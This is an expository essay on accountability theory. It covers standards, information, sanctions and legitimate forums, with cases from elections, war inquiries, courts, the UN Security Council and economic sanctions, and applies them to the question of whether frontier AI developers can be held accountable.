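# Holding frontier AI developers accountable through sanctions and pressure

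## What it means to hold an actor accountable

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are firms that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. These private companies decide much of what they build, how they test it and when they release it, and their decisions affect people who have never dealt with them and have no vote in their affairs. Observers disagree on whether anyone holds these firms to account. Like other companies, they answer to owners, customers and courts. But *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that neither market pressure nor law is strong enough to make today's AI products reliably accountable. Kun contrasts them with networking equipment, whose makers submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices, and with cars, which must by law pass a roadworthiness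 inspection. He supports this judgement with examples, and how far readers agree with it depends partly on what they mean by accountability.

### The definition and its four conditions

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 study of the European Union, notes that the direction has since reversed, and citizens now demand an account from those who govern them.

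Most modern definitions keep the idea of giving an account and add a penalty. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (2003) quotes Andreas Schedler's definition, under which A is accountable to B when A must inform B about its past or future actions, justify them, and suffer punishment for misconduct. The duty to inform and explain is called answerability. Without it, nobody would know whom to sanction or for what, but a powerful actor that only answers questions is not yet accountable.

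Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a person, such as a minister or journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor first informs the forum about its conduct. After a failure, this usually means explaining and justifying that conduct. The forum then questions the actor and may challenge the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

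Scholars have argued over whether that last step belongs in the definition, since some would settle for reporting, justification and debate. Bovens requires a possible sanction, because without one the actor is only supplying information and has committed itself to nothing. The sanction need not be imposed, so a regulator that inspects a firm and finds nothing wrong has still held it to account. Bovens prefers the milder word "consequences", partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. The body that judges also need not be the one that punishes. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. On this view, openness alone is not enough, because a government or a firm can publish a great deal without any particular forum reading it, asking questions or reaching a verdict.

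Information and sanctions are still not enough. A blackmailer has both. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, therefore add a requirement of legitimacy. People must generally recognise the standard of judgement, and they must recognise the authority of both parties, the power-wielder's to exercise its powers and the accountability holder's to call it to account. Put together, these accounts give four conditions. A power-wielder is accountable when there is

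- a recognised standard for its conduct,
- information about that conduct,
- an available sanction, meaning a cost for failing the standard,
- an accountability holder with the right to impose that cost.

Accountability comes in degrees. Keohane notes that the holder may not know what to ask, that the power-wielder may not tell everything, and that the sanction may fail to change anything. Sanctions also tend to hurt the holder, which limits their use. A formal right to demand an account does little if the holder cannot exercise it. Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but Keohane points out that a member who demanded an account from him could not have expected to live long. Accountability also trades off against efficiency, and Keohane allows that a power-wielder can face too much of it.

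### Authorisation, checks and coercion

Authorising someone gives them the right to exercise a power but does not settle whether they are accountable to anyone. Keohane's example is Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, who has authority to act on behalf of a people but is not accountable to them. Constitutions sometimes separate the two deliberately. Justices of the United States Supreme Court serve for life on salaries that Congress cannot reduce, because their task includes defending principles in the face of public hostility. Conversely, Grant and Keohane point out that nobody remotely representative of the world's population authorised multinational firms to act, and that this is no reason to exempt such firms from accountability. People who think accountability applies only to delegated authority tend to overlook these firms.

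Checks and balances constrain power before a decision takes effect, by requiring the consent of several bodies with different interests, so that one of them can stop it. Accountability comes after the conduct. Grant and Keohane illustrate the difference with the US Constitution, in which the president's veto is a check and impeachment is an accountability mechanism. A veto implies no wrongdoing, whereas impeachment is a process for exposing and judging what an official has done, and it may end in removal.

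Accountability is for past conduct, but it also affects what people do next, because those who expect a sanction may avoid actions that would lead to one. Kun includes this effect in his model of the process, which ends with an update to the AI system after the sanction.

The line between a check and a sanction is not fully settled. Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the consequences an actor may face, while Grant and Keohane would class that power as a check. Their distinction is more useful for AI developers because it separates requiring approval before a model's release, which is a check, from ordering the firm to withdraw the model after a breach, which is a sanction. Bovens's classification works better in one situation, where the authority refuses approval because of how the applicant behaved last time.

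Coercion is harder to separate from accountability, because people who coerce so often say that they are holding someone accountable. Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the seminar draft of the 2005 article, discuss the case of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic. There was substantial evidence that he had ordered large-scale ethnic cleansing. In 1999 NATO, led by the United States, went to war to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. Grant and Keohane call the war "punishment through coercion", even if concern about abuses lay behind it. Milosevic later lost an election, fraudulently claimed victory, fell from power and then appeared before an international tribunal at The Hague. The election and the tribunal were forms of accountability, but the pressure that the United States put on the Serbian government to hand him over was not, even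 though it helped to bring about the trial.

The war over Kosovo lacked a party with a recognised right to judge the Serbian government, and a procedure in which that government could answer. It did have a standard. The published article cites an independent commission on Kosovo, which judged the war legitimate because it was meant to protect an innocent population, though technically illegal under the United Nations Charter. The war also harmed Serbia. So a use of force may be defensible, even right, without holding anyone accountable.

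Holding an actor accountable can involve force. Kun's example is Magna Carta, the 1215 charter between the king of England and his barons. Clause 61 provided for twenty-five elected barons to watch over the liberties it granted. Any four of them could bring an offence before the king and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter by arms. They judged the king by terms he had granted, and the charter specified who could judge him.

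In 2003, Keohane had defined an accountability relationship more loosely, as one in which an actor claims that it ought to have influence over another and actually has it. He accepted that this definition makes almost every organisation accountable to some extent. Under it, a state that demands explanations from its neighbour and then attacks in the name of justice also comes close to holding that neighbour accountable. The 2005 article excludes such a state by requiring that the right to judge be generally recognised. But where people dispute who has that right, they will also dispute whether a given act was accountability or coercion, and no definition can resolve that disagreement.

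### Who may hold power to account

Grant and Keohane find two answers in democratic thought to the question of who is entitled to hold the powerful accountable, based on different theories of legitimacy. In the participation model, the people affected by a power are entitled to judge it. The reasoning is that individuals should be free to decide for themselves and that they count equally, so each should have an equal say in decisions that have to be collective. In the delegation model, the people who entrusted the power have that right. On this view, power becomes authority only when someone hands it over for a purpose, and abusing it means exceeding the limits of the office or betraying that purpose.

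Each model leaves open how much discretion the power-wielder should have. In the delegation model, he may be an agent in the economist's sense, an employee who fails whenever he departs from what his principal wants. Or he may be a trustee, who can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within his authority and served the purpose of his office. Judges fit only the trustee version, because they must resist the people who appointed them when the law demands it. In the participation model, direct democracy expects officials to carry out the people's instructions, while the populist variant lets a leader act first and has the public approve or reject the outcome.

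The two models are hard to tell apart in national elections, because voters both give a government its power and live under it. The difference is easier to see in international bodies such as the World Bank. Member states created the Bank and fund it, and its officers answer to them. In Grant and Keohane's account, Joseph Stiglitz, once its chief economist, was forced out after severely antagonising the US government, which is how delegation should work. Yet the Bank also speaks of empowering the poor, and campaigners call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the people its projects affect. Bank officials reply that the campaigners themselves answer to no one. Each side has a point under one of the models, so agreeing on "more accountability" would not resolve their disagreement.

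Both models are hard to apply to a private firm. The participation model has to limit which affected people get a say. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol would have a right to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. A widely used AI model raises the same difficulty. The delegation model gives a clearer answer, that the firm is accountable to its shareholders, but the 2004 draft notes that there is little reason to expect stockholders to object when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders. A developer that answers fully to its investors is therefore accountable under the delegation model but may be unaccountable under the participation model, so the firm's critics and defenders can both be right.

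### The mechanisms

In his 2003 article, Keohane identified eight accountability mechanisms, all of which he found in contemporary democracies. He classified them by the sanction available to those holding an actor accountable, because information channels are harder to tell apart.

| Mechanism | Accountability holder | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Removal, narrower tasks and discretion, lower pay |
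| Supervisory | A body with authority to oversee another, such as a legislature or a board of directors | A changed mandate, restraints on action, loss of office |
| Electoral | Voters | Refusal of re-election |
| Fiscal | Funding bodies | Reduced or withheld funds |
| Legal | Courts and quasi-judicial bodies | From restricted authority to criminal penalties |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lower share price, costlier capital, lost custom |
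| Participatory | Co-workers, clients and professional peers | Adverse peer review, clients' complaints or departure |
| Public reputational | The public and informed critics | Loss of standing |

Several of these mechanisms are not democratic. A well-run bureaucracy and the courts both hold junior officials accountable without giving ordinary people any control over those at the top. In market accountability, particular investors and customers, rather than the market as a whole, hold the firm accountable, and they generally do so by leaving it instead of demanding that it change. Asking for explanations plays a small part, although Keohane notes that publicly traded firms disclose far more than private ones. Public reputation contributes to all the other mechanisms, and Keohane reserves the separate category for cases where it can operate by itself. For example, almost no other mechanism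 reaches Supreme Court justices, but they must justify their decisions in writing, and a devastating critique of an opinion can hurt them.

Keohane does not rank the mechanisms of accountability by strength, and says any of them can be very effective or nearly useless. In universities, for example, the formal hierarchy is often weak, while reputation is a powerful incentive. The mechanisms overlap and seem to work best in combination, as when a legislature damages an agency's reputation by cutting its budget. Even elections may hold politicians accountable for their past conduct less than people suppose.

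When Grant and Keohane returned to the subject, they listed seven mechanisms. They left out electoral accountability as irrelevant to contemporary global institutions and replaced participatory accountability with peer accountability, in which organisations evaluate one another. Participatory accountability relies on people who work alongside the power-wielder and see its behaviour at first hand, whereas a peer may be an outside organisation with relevant expertise. In 1995 the campaign group Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to dump an oil installation with 5,000 tons of oil on board in the North Sea. Greenpeace later conceded that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. Grant and Keohane use the certifier's finding, which embarrassed Greenpeace, as their example of peer accountability, with Greenpeace as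 the power-wielder.

Even fewer of the mechanisms on the shorter list apply to firms. Domestic law and supervision apply at home, but across borders, according to the 2004 draft, only the market and reputation do, and these work better on consumer brands than on firms the public has barely heard of. Keohane (2008), in *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, applied the seven mechanisms to multinational corporations and advised them to build institutional links with advocacy groups and other firms so that they hear of demands in time to respond. Kun's examples for AI cover several of the same mechanisms. A manager can review a developer's work, outside groups can audit a developer and publish what they find, and a regulator can audit it under rules. Kun also lists voters, but they can remove only policymakers, since AI companies are not elected.

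### Four cases

The four conditions are easiest to see when a regulator fines a bank. Statute sets the standard, reporting duties and inspections provide the information, and the law specifies the penalty and the authority that may impose it. For this reason, Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type. But it still faces what he calls the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to decisions in a large organisation, and an outsider can seldom tell who did what. Fining the bank as a whole avoids having to find out. The alternatives are to blame the head of the organisation, to hold every member responsible for everything, or to judge each person by their own part. Bovens thinks the last is the fairest, but it requires the most information.

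A minister whom voters remove from office has also been held accountable, under both of Grant and Keohane's models. The sanction is severe, and the constitution gives voters the right to impose it. The standard is much vaguer than the bank's. Voters give no reasons, and they may punish a lawful decision because they think it unwise or unjust. Grant and Keohane accept this as a proper ground for a sanction. The weakest of the four conditions here is voters' knowledge of the minister's conduct, which varies from case to case.

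Suppose a country bombs its neighbour for allegedly breaking a treaty. This is coercion rather than accountability, because the attacker has appointed itself judge and nobody else recognises its right to do so. That is true even if the neighbour did break the treaty, the evidence is good and the bombing clearly harms it. It would still be coercion if the neighbour reformed as a result, because the conditions for accountability concern the relation between the two states, not the success of the bombing.

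A boycott of a firm for lawful conduct is hard to classify, and many disputes over AI developers will resemble it. Customers have a sanction they are free to use, but whether they also have a standard depends on their grievance. In the late 1990s, activists attacked the sportswear company Nike because its contractors employed people in miserable conditions for low pay. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but Grant and Keohane treat this as accountability because widely shared norms about labour and fairness can serve as the standard even where no statute does. If the boycotters had wanted Nike to adopt a preference of their own that few others recognised as an obligation, the same loss of sales would have been only pressure.

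The legal scholar Richard Stewart would not have counted even the Nike campaign as accountability. He wanted to reserve the word for relations in which a specified holder is entitled to demand an account, evaluate it and impose sanctions, and he classed markets, peers and reputation among "other responsiveness-promoting measures". Keohane (2006), in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop*, replied that definitions are more or less useful, never simply correct. He proposed calling accountability specific where such entitlements exist and diffuse where they do not. In practice, he thought, the two differ in how much the holder can do to the power-wielder by giving or withholding resources, which is a matter of degree. At one extreme, the holder can remove the power-wielder from its role. Diffuse forms usually only constrain it, though there are exceptions, such as tenured academics,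 who fear their peers more than their deans.

Stewart is right that a boycott may involve very little answerability, since customers may stop buying without giving a reason and the firm owes them no explanation. In Keohane's terms, a boycott is still a diffuse form of accountability, provided that people beyond the boycotters recognise the standard being applied to the firm. In a bad year, it may cost the firm more than a regulator's fine.

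## How governments are held accountable for using force

A government that goes to war can do more harm than almost anyone else who holds power, and in a democracy it answers first to its voters. Voters can remove a president from office, though they cannot fine him or put him on trial. Political scientists have tried to determine how much the fear of losing office restrains leaders and how often voters remove them for what they did.

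### What an election can deter

Robert Barro published the first formal model of this kind in 1973. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) developed it further. Both models assume that politicians pursue their own interests once elected, so voters do best to ignore campaign promises and judge incumbents on their record.

A much simplified version shows the logic. Suppose an incumbent values each term in office at W, and values a term that starts after the next election at only a fraction d of that. He has one chance to abuse his power, say by starting an unjustified war, and would gain R from it. If he does, voters detect the abuse and remove him with probability q. If he restrains himself, they keep re-electing him. His future terms are then worth dW + d²W + d³W and so on, which adds up to dW/(1 − d). Abuse puts that whole sum at risk with probability q, so restraint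 pays when

R ≤ q · dW/(1 − d)

Suppose a term in office is worth 1 to a leader (W = 1), each later term counts for 0.8 as much as the one before (d = 0.8), and voters catch half of all abuses (q = 0.5). His future terms are then worth 0.8/0.2 = 4. He loses half of that on average if he abuses his power, so the limit is 2, and only an abuse worth more than two terms in office tempts him. If voters caught only one abuse in ten, the limit would drop to 0.4.

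An official in a final term has no future terms to lose, so any gain makes abuse worthwhile. Barro's model has a further difficulty if everyone knows which term will be the last, because voters expect misbehaviour in that term and refuse to grant it. The term before it then becomes the last in practice, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term until voters have no control left. Ferejohn avoids this by assuming that the game has no known end. He suggests thinking of the players as political parties, which outlive their leaders and can discipline them internally.

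George W. Bush's second term may illustrate this. He could not run again after 2004. In November 2006 his party lost both houses of Congress, largely over the war in Iraq. He replaced his defence secretary, and two months later he ordered more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq. Voters had punished his party, but this did not change the policy. Bush may also have believed that the extra troops would work, and we cannot use the model to tell a leader with nothing to lose from one acting on conviction.

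In Ferejohn's own model, unlike the formula above, voters cannot observe what the incumbent does. They see only how well off they are, which depends on his effort and on luck, so they re-elect him if their welfare reaches a threshold they have set. If the threshold is too high, he gives up and takes what he can while in office, and if it is too low, he makes little effort. Even the best threshold removes some incumbents who were only unlucky. In Ferejohn's example, the incumbent keeps his job only when conditions fall in the better half of the possible range. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in this solution. Voters do better if they start out strict and grow more lenient, because the prospect of easier re-election later makes an incumbent work harder now. With the correction, the chance of losing office in the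 same example starts at one half and falls towards about 32 per cent.

Ferejohn also shows that divided voters lose control of the incumbent. If each voter looks only at his own share of the benefits, the incumbent can favour a bare majority and let the others compete to join it by accepting less, until he has to give almost nothing to anyone. Voters keep control only if they judge him by a common measure, such as the state of the whole country. A government can use a similar tactic when it fights a war with volunteers from a small part of the population, since most voters can support the war with little sacrifice.

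### How voters judge in practice

*Democracy, Elections, and Accountability for Economic Outcomes* (Cheibub and Przeworski, 1999) tested whether leaders lose office more often when the economy does badly, as the models suggest. According to Maravall (2005), in *Accountability and the survival of governments*, it found that past economic conditions had no effect on a prime minister's chances of staying in office in 99 democracies between 1950 and 1990. Cheibub and Przeworski also found that in 148 of 310 peaceful changes of prime minister (48 per cent), politicians from the incumbent's own party or coalition had removed them, as Margaret Thatcher's colleagues did in 1990. Colleagues may act because they expect to lose the next election, in which case they are enforcing the voters' judgement early. But Maravall points out that where colleagues' criteria differ from the voters', a prime minister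 has to fear plots by colleagues as much as the electorate.

Many other studies find that governments do lose votes when the economy is weak, particularly where one party governs alone and voters can tell whom to blame. Both findings can be true, because a government can lose votes and still survive. Voters also find excuses for leaders they like. Maravall and Przeworski found that in Spain, more than half of the governing party's voters came up with reasons to keep supporting it in hard times. Marx and Pons offer more encouraging evidence from national elections worldwide between 1946 and 2018. They compared countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won, and found that a change of government improved national performance, most of all where other constraints on the executive were weak.

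The most careful evidence on how voters respond to war casualties comes from *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), in which Karol and Miguel compared the change in George W. Bush's vote share between 2000 and 2004 across the fifty states and Washington, D.C. States with more dead and wounded in Iraq, relative to their population, moved away from him. There had been about 10,000 American casualties by election day, and Karol and Miguel infer that without them Bush would have won nearly 2 per cent more of the national vote. High-casualty states might have turned against him for some other reason, so they also checked casualties that occurred after the election. These showed no relation to the vote, which supports the view that the earlier losses caused the shift.

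Bush won anyway. Karol and Miguel also warn that their method captures only differences between states, so it would miss any support the war won him everywhere, for example by rallying the country. They therefore cannot rule out that the war helped him overall. The local effect was also uneven, with little sign of it in the South or in states he had carried in 2000. In the 2006 midterm elections, according to UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election*, voters punished members of Congress whose districts had suffered disproportionate losses in the preceding weeks. American voters thus seem to punish politicians for American casualties, though not necessarily enough to remove them.

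Another worry is that voters punish leaders for things no leader controls. The best-known example is a series of shark attacks on the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the affected counties by more than 3 percentage points that November, according to Salon (2022). They found similar effects for droughts and floods, and concluded that voters who are suffering punish the government whether or not it is to blame.

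The shark result has not held up well. Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected every fatal shark attack in US history and county returns from every presidential election between 1872 and 2012, and found no systematic effect. They also argued that neighbouring coastal counties tend to swing together for many reasons. Allowing for this raises the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance from about 1 per cent to about 32 per cent, according to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*. Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks influence elections in general, so the longer series had no bearing on their argument. Their reply answers the objection based on other elections, but not the one about New Jersey counties swinging together.

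College football has prompted a similar dispute. Healy, Malhotra and Mo estimated that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election added 1.61 percentage points to the incumbent's vote, according to their abstract, reprinted by Computational Legal Studies. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, Fowler and Montagnes recount that they expected a real effect to be stronger where people care more about the sport, found that it was not, and called the result a probable false positive. Two of the original researchers later contributed to *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, which replicated the football study and two others. In a further exchange, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, they agreed that the evidence was weaker than earlier research had suggested but maintained that their critics overstated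 the case.

Even if floods or droughts do affect how people vote, voters may be acting sensibly, because, as Maravall notes, they may be reacting to how well the government responded, which it does control. Punishing incumbents for events they don't control would still weaken deterrence. If voters in the numerical example also removed one in ten incumbents who had done nothing wrong, restraint would protect incumbents less, because they might lose office anyway, and the limit would drop from 2 to about 1.1.

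### Legislatures and inquiries

A legislature can act between elections, and its members can find out more than an ordinary voter. Its oldest instrument is control of funds, and Keohane traces the seventeenth-century rise of the English parliament largely to it. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the operation, with up to 30 more days allowed for a safe withdrawal. Requiring approval in advance is a check, while ending a war after judging how a president has conducted it is closer to a sanction.

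In the summer of 1973, Congress used its control over spending to end President Richard Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, which had continued after American troops left Vietnam. Nixon vetoed the first version of a ban on spending for combat in Indochina. Weakened by the Watergate scandal, he then accepted a compromise that allowed the bombing to continue until 15 August, and it ended that day.

In 2011 the same powers failed to stop American involvement in Libya. President Barack Obama joined an air campaign there in March and continued it past the 60 days allowed without congressional authorisation. His lawyers argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. In June the House of Representatives refused to authorise the campaign, but on the same day it refused to restrict the funds. The campaign ran until October. Congress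 had the information and the means to stop it, but its members did not agree to use them.

Official inquiries can give a reasoned account of who did what, which a vote cannot. They can rarely punish anyone, so their effect depends on who acts on the findings. In September 1982 a Lebanese militia allied with Israel killed hundreds of civilians, and by some estimates many more, in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. The Israeli government set up a commission under Yitzhak Kahan, the president of the Supreme Court. It found that the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, bore personal responsibility for ignoring the danger of a massacre, and recommended that he leave his post. Sharon gave up the defence ministry in February 1983, but he stayed in the cabinet and became prime minister in 2001.

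Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion, and concluded that Britain had joined before exhausting the peaceful options. Tony Blair, the prime minister responsible, had left office nine years earlier. In autumn 2016 the House of Commons voted down a motion for a parliamentary committee to investigate further. The inquiry provided answerability by giving the public a detailed explanation, and it damaged Blair's reputation, but it came too late for any sanction that depended on his holding office.

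### Courts and international tribunals

Courts come closest to meeting all four conditions for accountability, but judges often decline jurisdiction over the use of force because they hold that decisions about war belong to other branches of government.

Dutch courts have held their own state liable to foreigners for what its soldiers did abroad. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, an enclave that the United Nations had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Around 350 of the men had taken refuge in the compound of the Dutch peacekeepers, who sent them out with the other refugees. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of the relatives' losses, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving if they had been able to stay.

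In 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the US government had linked to chemical weapons and to Osama bin Laden. The factory's owners denied this and sued. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed their claims without deciding whether the government had been right. It held that the justification for a military strike was a political question, unsuitable for judges to decide.

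International tribunals can try leaders whose own courts will not. In 2012 the Special Court for Sierra Leone convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, of aiding and abetting atrocities that rebels committed in Sierra Leone, and sentenced him to 50 years in prison. But he had resigned in 2003 and gone into exile, and the court did not gain custody of him until 2006. Slobodan Milosevic also reached The Hague only after he had lost power.

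Powerful states can avoid complying with even a clear judgement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels against the government of Nicaragua and by mining the country's harbours. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings before the hearing on the merits, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The case had a standard, evidence and a competent judge, but no one could make the United States pay compensation, and it never did. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government.

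### The Security Council

The UN Security Council, which shielded the United States from that ruling, has more authority over the use of force than any other body. The UN Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation. Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent and can veto its decisions. Voters do not elect the Council as they elect a government. Keohane (2003) asked whether it could be accountable without elections, drawing on Charlotte Ku and Harold Jacobson's account of its practice.

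He went through his eight mechanisms and set three aside. The electoral mechanism does not exist, the International Court of Justice does not review whether the Council's acts are constitutional, and financial markets have little hold over it. The other five are relevant, but most of them are weak:

| Mechanism | How it applies to the Council | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The Secretary-General directs UN staff who carry out its decisions | States keep command of the troops they lend |
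| Supervisory | The Council can block a Secretary-General's second term | It disciplines the Secretary-General, not the Council |
| Fiscal | The General Assembly approves the budget, without a veto | The Assembly has few other powers over the Council |
| Participatory | States that supply troops could demand a say | They have no vote unless they are members |
| Public reputational | Governments, campaigners and scholars can criticise its reasoning | Much of its work is not transparent |

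Keohane considers supervision more effective than hierarchy, and gives the example of Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who failed to win a second term as UN Secretary-General because of American opposition. But in that case the Security Council's members were holding someone else to account. The UN hierarchy also covers only officials below the Council, and it has failed even with them. Keohane cites Srebrenica and the other safe areas in Bosnia, where no responsible UN official was punished. The remaining ways to hold the Council itself accountable are the budget, the troop-contributing states and public criticism.

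Members have used money to put pressure on the UN, though not always by right. The Soviet Union withheld payments over UN operations in the Congo in the early 1960s, and the United States entered a long dispute over unpaid dues in the 1980s. Keohane describes the Soviet refusal as an attempt to hold the UN accountable. Under the stricter definition he later adopted with Ruth Grant, withholding dues that the Charter requires looks more like coercion, since no rule entitled a member to judge the UN by doing so. States that contribute troops have a better claim to be heard but less power. In the late 1990s, almost two-thirds of the military personnel under UN command came from countries outside the Security Council, and those countries had no say in the initial mandate or the rules of engagement.

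Keohane thought public reputation was the most important accountability mechanism for a well-functioning Security Council, so he considered secrecy the Council's most serious fault. Before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the Council had quietly turned down a Belgian request to strengthen a UN mission. States that used force with the Council's authorisation often sent it only perfunctory reports. Keohane proposed more authority for the Secretary-General over his staff, a greater voice for states that supply troops or money, and, above all, more openness. These proposals would not change the veto, so the permanent members could still block any formal judgement of their own wars. Greater openness would only make doing so more embarrassing.

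### Economic sanctions between states

States also punish one another directly, by cutting off trade, finance or aid. Economic sanctions are supposed to cause enough loss that the target's leaders decide a policy isn't worth it, or that their citizens and business allies press them to change it. Sanctions can also deprive an army of money and parts, or make the sender's disapproval credible because the sender loses money too.

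How often sanctions succeed is disputed. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target moved towards the sender's goal and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and called a result of 9 or more a success. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases (35 per cent) counted as successes, and in the enlarged 2007 edition the rate was 34 per cent.

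In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in the book by Hufbauer and his colleagues and accepted only five, less than 5 per cent of all the cases. In his view, force had settled 18 of them, the target had never made the demanded concession in eight, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that the book had never claimed that sanctions achieved these results alone. Much of the gap arises because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace war, while Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether they help.

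Both rates measure only how often the target gave in, so they don't settle whether sanctions hold anyone accountable. But the low rates do suggest that governments considering a war have limited reason to fear sanctions.

Sanctions can also hurt the country that imposes them. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government bought grain elsewhere, much of it from Argentina, and American farmers resented losing a market. Ronald Reagan promised during his election campaign to end the embargo and did so in April 1981, although Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

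Sanctions often do the most harm to people in the target country who had no part in its government's decisions. The Security Council imposed an embargo on nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and kept most of it in place until 2003. Iraqis could not vote Saddam Hussein out, and many became poor while he stayed in power. A UNICEF survey in 1999 suggested that child mortality had doubled. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed later surveys in 2017 and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data and that no such rise had occurred. Iraqis still suffered real hardship, which helped turn the Council towards measures aimed at particular people, such as asset freezes and travel bans.

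Some economic sanctions come closer to meeting the four conditions than others. The embargo on Iraq nearly met them. The UN Charter prohibited the invasion of Kuwait, the invasion was plain to see, and Article 41 gave the Security Council the right to respond with economic measures. But the embargo mostly harmed people other than the power-wielder. The American embargo on Cuba is a weaker case, because the United States alone sets the demands and judges whether Cuba has met them. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly called for an end to it since 1992, so the embargo is closer to coercion than to accountability.

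The sanctions that Western states imposed on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 are harder to classify as accountability or coercion. In the UN General Assembly, 141 states condemned the invasion, so the standard was widely recognised. But the Security Council could not authorise sanctions because Russia has a veto, and many of the states that condemned the invasion did not join the sanctions. People who think a broad majority of states can confer the right to punish will call the sanctions accountability, while those who think only the Security Council can confer it will call them coercion, even if they consider them justified.

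### Foreigners without a vote

In the model of elections, everything depends on q, the probability that voters punish an abuse. The foreigners whom a democracy kills or injures have no vote, so their suffering raises q only as far as voters at home care about it. Karol and Miguel's study counted American casualties, including some private contractors, but it does not show whether voters also punished the government for Iraqi casualties. The Obama administration's reading of "hostilities" had the same bias, since it depended partly on the danger to American forces. Voters and legislators may therefore have little reason to stop a war that is safe for their own soldiers, however many foreigners it kills.

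Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, uses "external accountability" to mean accountability to the people affected by the use of power. He considers it morally more important than accountability to those who delegated the power, but admits that he has no satisfactory solution to its failures. He thinks extremely powerful states seem virtually immune if they refuse to accept it. The delegation model explains who may remove a leader, but it does not show that a government owes an account only to its own citizens. The family of a civilian killed by a foreign air strike may still have a claim to an explanation or redress, though foreign families seldom have a court that will hear them. The US military makes condolence payments to some civilians it has harmed, but treats them as gestures of sympathy that admit no fault.

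Keohane puts some hope in what he calls ripple effects inside powerful democracies. Criticism from abroad gives a government's domestic opponents arguments and moral support, and it worries other citizens who care about their country's reputation. He thought the American public reacted remarkably mildly to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and he credited the stronger reaction abroad with keeping the issue alive. Military courts convicted eleven soldiers, all of low rank, and the army demoted the general who had run its prisons in Iraq. Photographs of the abuse became public in April 2004, and American voters re-elected the president that November.

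## How AI firms differ from governments as targets of accountability

Governments often escape punishment for the harm they do, but their own voters can at least remove them. The public has no such power over the head of a private AI firm. Some critics conclude that frontier developers hold dangerous power and are less accountable for it than governments are. Their argument has four steps:

- Whoever can do grave harm to others should be accountable to them.
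- Governments can do such harm, and they are accountable for it, though imperfectly, because others can remove and sanction them.
- AI firms can also do grave harm, but they hold no elected office.
- AI firms therefore escape the accountability that governments face.

If the critics mean only that AI firms don't face elections, they are right, but the same is true of every private company. If they mean that nobody can hold AI firms accountable, their conclusion doesn't follow, because elections are only one of Keohane's eight accountability mechanisms. They would also have to show that nothing else does for firms what elections do for governments, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

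### Whom the powerful should answer to

The claim that the powerful owe an account to the people they could gravely harm applies the participation model only to serious harm. This limit excludes people whom a decision barely affects, but those who remain may still be unable to act together. Grant and Keohane argue that no institution defines who belongs to a world public and that few people feel they belong to one. They cite a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s, in which only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. The people an AI model might harm are similarly scattered, so a court, a regulator or their own government has to act for them. This can be enough to hold a company accountable, as when a haulage company answers to police and courts for deaths its lorries cause, without giving other road users a vote.

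Governments are accountable mainly within their own borders. Abroad, according to Grant and Keohane, very powerful democracies face only the judgement of other states and damage to their reputation. A foreigner harmed by an American AI model has no vote over either its developer or the American government.

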